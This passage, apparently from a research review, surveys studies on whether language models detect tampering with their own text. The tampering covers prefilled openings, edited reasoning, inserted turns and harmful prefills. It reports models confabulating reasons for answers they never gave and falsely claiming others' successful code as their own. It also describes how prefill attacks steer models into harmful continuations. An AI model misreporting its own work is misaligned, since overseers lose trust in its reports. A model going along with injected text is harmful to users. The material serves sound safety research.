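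Cetoli also tried a replacement that hinted at the tampering, the phrase "Mandela effect", which is the popular name for a false memory that many people share. The hint made little difference. Replies remarked on the phrase 22% of the time, against 16% for the ordinary objects, and derailed 89% of the time, against 78%.

"Typo" is a reasonable guess, since most odd words in training text are mistakes. But a model that could use its own surprisal would have reason to drop that explanation as the swaps accumulated. To take invented numbers, suppose "rowboat" appears where the model was about to write "the", and the model had given it a probability of one in a billion, a surprisal of 20.7 nats. Suppose also that somebody tampers with one conversation in a million and picks the new word at random from a list of 1,000. A slip and a swap are then equally likely. If "rowboat" appears in place of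 an expected "the" a second time, and the model now gives it a probability of one in 100 because it has already appeared once, the odds favor tampering by 100 to 1. Some of Cetoli's examples contain six swaps, which is very strong evidence of tampering, but almost no model concluded that it had happened.

The benchmark can't show whether models treated the word as written by someone else or merely as strange, because it has no comparison with equally strange words in other settings. It could compare the results with the same sentences in a user's draft, or with unlikely words the model itself produced at a high temperature.

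### Edited reasoning

A long reasoning block gives a tamperer more text to alter, but it also gives the model more evidence of tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The models reasoned about problems from two difficult multiple-choice tests and a mathematics competition. The researchers edited a random half of the reasoning texts, so guessing whether a text had been edited would score 50%.

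The researchers warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning and asked them to say yes or no to whether it had been changed. In some trials, the researchers had deleted the second half. In others, they had replaced it all with another model's reasoning on the same problem, or added one sentence about the Amazon rainforest at a random point. Accuracy was modestly above 50%, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Models did best at detecting the rainforest sentence. Accuracy was mostly similar or lower when the researchers asked during the reasoning instead of after it. Without the warning, accuracy was no better than chance.

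The replacement trials are the most informative about surprise. The other model's reasoning was competent and on topic, so it differed mainly in its wording and its route to the answer. A passage that long should contain far more evidence of another author than the ten words that were enough in the basil example, yet the models did barely better than chance. They may not have registered the difference, or they may have registered it without connecting it to the question.

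The researchers also tested whether models' knowledge of their own reasoning helped them detect edits. They gave models another model's reasoning, told them so, and asked whether someone had edited it. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, no model did significantly better with its own reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with other models'. Napa and colleagues conclude that models notice abnormal reasoning in general and have no special knowledge of their own.

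That is the most likely reading, but the experiment was a weak test of self-knowledge. It used only the deletion and the rainforest sentence, and any careful reader can spot a sentence about rainforests in someone else's geometry proof. Rewording a few steps in another model's style would be a better test, because only a reader who knew the original style would have an advantage.

The researchers then told the models that one step had changed and asked which. The models found the rainforest sentence 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on MMLU-Pro, but a deleted or reworded step only a few percent of the time. In another run, a language model wrote an inserted sentence about the problem that didn't follow from the previous step, and accuracy at deciding whether the reasoning was edited fell well below 50%. A model that always answered "no" would score about 50%, so these models either suspected untouched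 reasoning more often than edited reasoning or sometimes failed to answer in the required form.

In the successful detections that the researchers show, the models cite ordinary inconsistencies. Kimi K2.5 noticed that a run through the answer options jumped from G to I. It also picked out a reworded sentence because all the others of its kind began with "This means". Qwen3 noticed that the reasoning had attached the wrong letters to three options. All of these inconsistencies would also raise surprisal. For example, an "I" is unlikely right after a discussion of option G. They would also be noticeable in text that someone else wrote.

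### Disowning an insertion and drifting back from it

Wang and colleagues measured whether models detected and resisted an inserted preference. They counted a detection if the model answered "not me" when asked whether it had written all of its earlier text, and resistance if its final choice went against the inserted text. They used only questions on which a model made the same choice in seven rephrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

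When the inserted text argued against Opus 4.5's usual choice, the model disowned 34% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those that opened its answer, and 9% of those in an earlier turn. It disowned none of its own untouched replies, even though it sampled them at temperature 1, which sometimes produces unlikely words. If Opus 4.5 uses surprise at all, it takes more than an occasional unlikely word for it to disown text.

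Disowning an insertion and returning to one's own choice often occurred separately. When the insertion opened the answer, Opus 4.5 disowned it but went along with it in 28% of cases, and returned to its own choice without disowning it in 12%. When the insertion was a made-up earlier turn, the model disowned it but went along with it in 4% of cases, and returned to its own choice without disowning it in 28%. Across eight models, all three kinds of insertion and both directions of argument, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was 0.08.

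Models that return to their own preference after a tampered turn also confabulate reasons for the change. In one example, the researchers made up a turn in which Opus 4.5 preferred an open-plan office. When asked for a final answer, the model chose a private nook and explained away an earlier answer it had never given: "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially."

On 331 questions about ethics and about how an AI describes itself, such as whether it seeks power, resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of insertions that the model disowns and the share of its own text that it claims. Opus 4.5 called the question leading or said that it had overthought its first answer. Its values were enough to make it change course, so resistance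 is poor evidence that a model has recognized an insertion.

### Style, content and formatting

By default, the tested model had written the insertions itself, on instructions to argue for a given option. Claude models disowned the insertions more often when another model had rephrased them, which multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of doing so by 4.7, but rephrasing had almost no consistent effect on resistance. Reversing the argument mainly affected resistance, multiplying Opus 4.5's odds of resisting by 32 and its odds of disowning the text by only 1.7. Gemini 3 Flash didn't fit this pattern, since whether it disowned the text depended on the direction of the argument and not on rephrasing.

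When the writer of the insertions had five of Opus 4.5's real answers to imitate, detection fell from 34% to 6% in reasoning and to zero in openings and earlier turns.

Cruder cues worked even better. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% when the researchers let it think before giving its verdict. Nearly all its explanations pointed to the visible marker that opened the imitation reasoning block, which it rarely produces in answer to a casual question. For inserted openings, it mostly mentioned style, but it also objected to claims of tastes and sensations that it says it doesn't have. These explanations may be confabulated, so experiments that change one cue at a time are better evidence.

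In one accidental experiment, removing the hidden tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages shifted Opus 4.5's answers about authorship by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on software tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the bias toward claiming successful work when it claimed to have written a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed its test, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead denied writing almost every software transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

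### Which cues surprisal would pick up

Among these studies, only Cetoli's measured surprisal, and only on the tokens after a swap. Matching the cues to surprisal therefore means inferring how each cue would affect a model's predictions.

| Cue in the inserted text | Likely effect on its surprisal | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's phrasing | A small rise at many words | Claude models disowned more, Gemini 3 Flash did not |
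| Imitation of the model's own answers | A fall | Claude models disowned much less |
| A preference the model doesn't hold | A rise where the text states the preference | Slightly more disowned, much more resistance |
| A visible reasoning marker | A sharp rise at the marker | Opus 4.5 cited it almost every time |
| A hidden formatting tag | A sharp rise where the tag starts | Varied with the kind of transcript |
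| Text entirely in capitals | A large rise, fading as the text goes on | Opus 4.5 disowned 88%, Gemma 3 27B 1% |
| A successful result | Little or none | Gemini models and GPT-5.2 claimed more |
| A clash with the model's later answer | None, since the answer comes afterwards | Opus 4.5 cited it in half its explanations for earlier turns |

We would expect the Claude results for phrasing and imitation whether surprise drove the verdict or the model could recognize its own style.

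Other rows are evidence against surprise being the main cue. The figures for capitals come from an experiment in which the researchers rewrote insertions in absurd styles. Gemma 3 27B disowned 1% of the texts in capitals, 33% of those in pirate dialect, and 96% of those in cutesy internet baby talk. Capitals must be very surprising at the start of a reply, so surprise alone wasn't enough to make Gemma disown a text. DeepSeek V3 disowned none of the texts in capitals or pirate dialect, and 7.5% of those in baby talk. A passing test also makes models claim work as their own, though it doesn't change how predictable the words are.

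A contrary insertion should be less surprising on questions where the model's own answers vary. When questions were grouped by how consistently Opus 4.5 had answered them, resistance rose steeply with consistency, but detection stayed flat. The improbability of the opinion therefore seems to influence what Opus 4.5 goes on to say, but to have little influence on whether it attributes the text to itself. In the haggis experiments, by contrast, a mismatch with the question decided Llama's verdict, although those experiments compared topics, not opinions.

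### Finding the replaced turn in someone else's conversation

In another experiment, the same researchers gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from public collections, with one assistant turn sometimes replaced. Each model rated how likely it was that a given turn came from a different source than the others. The score is the chance that a replaced turn gets a higher rating than an original one, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, GPT-5.2 0.66, GPT-4o-mini 0.36 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.34.

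The task resembles spotting a change of author in a comment thread, because the models being tested hadn't written the original conversations. Relying on raw surprise could even make their judgments worse. Volunteers wrote the replies in one of the collections, while the replacements came from recent chat models, whose prose would be easier for another chat model to predict. That might be why some models scored below 0.5, though nobody has checked. In a casual conversation, GPT-4o-mini put the chance of tampering at 10% for a formal, bulleted reply that it had generated itself. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance at 85% and cited the change of style.

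Opus 4.6 was the best at detecting tampering but among the worst at listing which sentences someone had replaced. Claude Sonnet 4 typically named a single sentence when it had written none of the turn. A model that recorded its surprise at each word should be able to identify more than one sentence, so these verdicts seem to reflect more of an overall impression.

### Harmful answers and refusal

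Objections to harmful content, which Wang and colleagues tried to keep out of their main tests, explain much of what *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* found. That study made ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, continue replies to harmful requests after openings that someone else had written. It then asked each model, as Lindsey had, whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

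The models claimed on average 25.3% of the replies as intended in cases where the inserted opening changed whether they refused. Qwen3 14B best distinguished altered from unaltered replies, claiming about 87% of the unaltered ones and 12.7% of those with an inserted opening. Models with 3 or 4 billion weights claimed both kinds at similar rates or claimed the altered replies more often. Claiming an altered reply isn't plainly false, because the model did write everything after the opening.

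When models disowned a reply, Llama models mostly cited their policies and Gemma models a failure of their safety protocols. Qwen models mostly said only that they hadn't intended it. The researchers sorted 6,767 such disavowals into eight categories of explanation, which covered all but 0.4%. No category was for claims that somebody else wrote the words. The question partly encourages this, since it offers only intention or accident as answers.

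The researchers then suppressed the internal direction that governs refusal in six of the models. In all six, the difference between the claim rates for unaltered and inserted replies shrank to within 6 percentage points of zero. Suppressing random directions also narrowed the difference in the four smaller models, so some of the effect in those models may come from general disruption. The result was cleanest in Gemma 3 27B, where the difference on the full set of requests averaged 17.6 points after suppressing random directions and 2.4 points after suppressing the refusal direction.

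One control used harmless openings that were as long as the harmful ones but unrelated to the request, so they should have been very surprising. Qwen models claimed the resulting replies as their own about as often as they claimed their unaltered replies. For Qwen, then, a surprising opening wasn't enough, and the content had to be harmful. Gemma models distinguished the harmless openings at least as well as the harmful ones, so they must use something besides harm, which could be surprise or irrelevance.

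### Training a model to disown inserted answers

The same researchers fine-tuned nine of the models to claim unaltered replies and disown those with harmful insertions. They tried SFT, DPO and RL. For every model with 8 to 32 billion weights, all three methods widened the gap between how often it claimed unaltered replies and how often it claimed altered ones, even on requests not used in training.

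The improvement didn't carry over to a differently worded question, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Before training, only three of the nine models answered it noticeably differently for the two kinds of reply. After training, the difference fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 21.2 to between 13.2 and 16.4 for Gemma 3 12B, depending on the method. Gemma 3 27B answered the wrong way round before training and got worse after it. Most of the models also became more willing to continue from a harmful opening, by as much as 28.6 points, although the training had covered only the follow-up answer.

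Unlike SFT and on-policy RL, this training rewarded the model for distinguishing its own turns from altered ones. But authorship was correlated with harmfulness in the examples. Presumably, most unaltered replies to harmful requests were refusals and most altered ones were not, so a model could do well by claiming refusals as its own and disowning harmful answers, without detecting who wrote them.

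### What models mention without being asked

Almost all successful detections came after a direct question. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, under 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, they had replaced a reply with a passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked about that reply, but when asked to continue the conversation, it gave advice about the denier and never mentioned the passage. In *Prefill awareness*, a forum post from March 2026, Africa, Souly and colleagues had already described models' ability to detect tampering as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

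Opus 4.5's accuracy also fell in every condition when the question didn't mention a prefill attack. A warning at the start of the conversation raised its detection of contrary insertions by 24 to 28 points. But in untouched conversations with an earlier turn, the model abandoned its own stated preference 12% of the time with the warning, up from 1% without it.

Prior odds may explain much of this. A question or warning makes tampering more plausible, and without one, a moderately surprising turn isn't enough reason to report tampering. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't registered an insertion. But prior odds can't explain every case, since a passage about programming in a conversation about the Holocaust should be suspicious enough to report without a warning.

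Newer models may do better. In the experiment with replaced turns, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.52, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.71 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.80. The newest proprietary models in these studies are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Testing their successors this way is harder because newer Claude models reject prefilled openings, and some developer tools now hide this restriction. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), its software adds a user message whenever a conversation for such a model ends with an assistant turn. A tester who wanted the model to continue a half-written sentence would instead get a new turn, with the inserted text in the conversation history. Opus 4.5 detected the fewest insertions in that condition.
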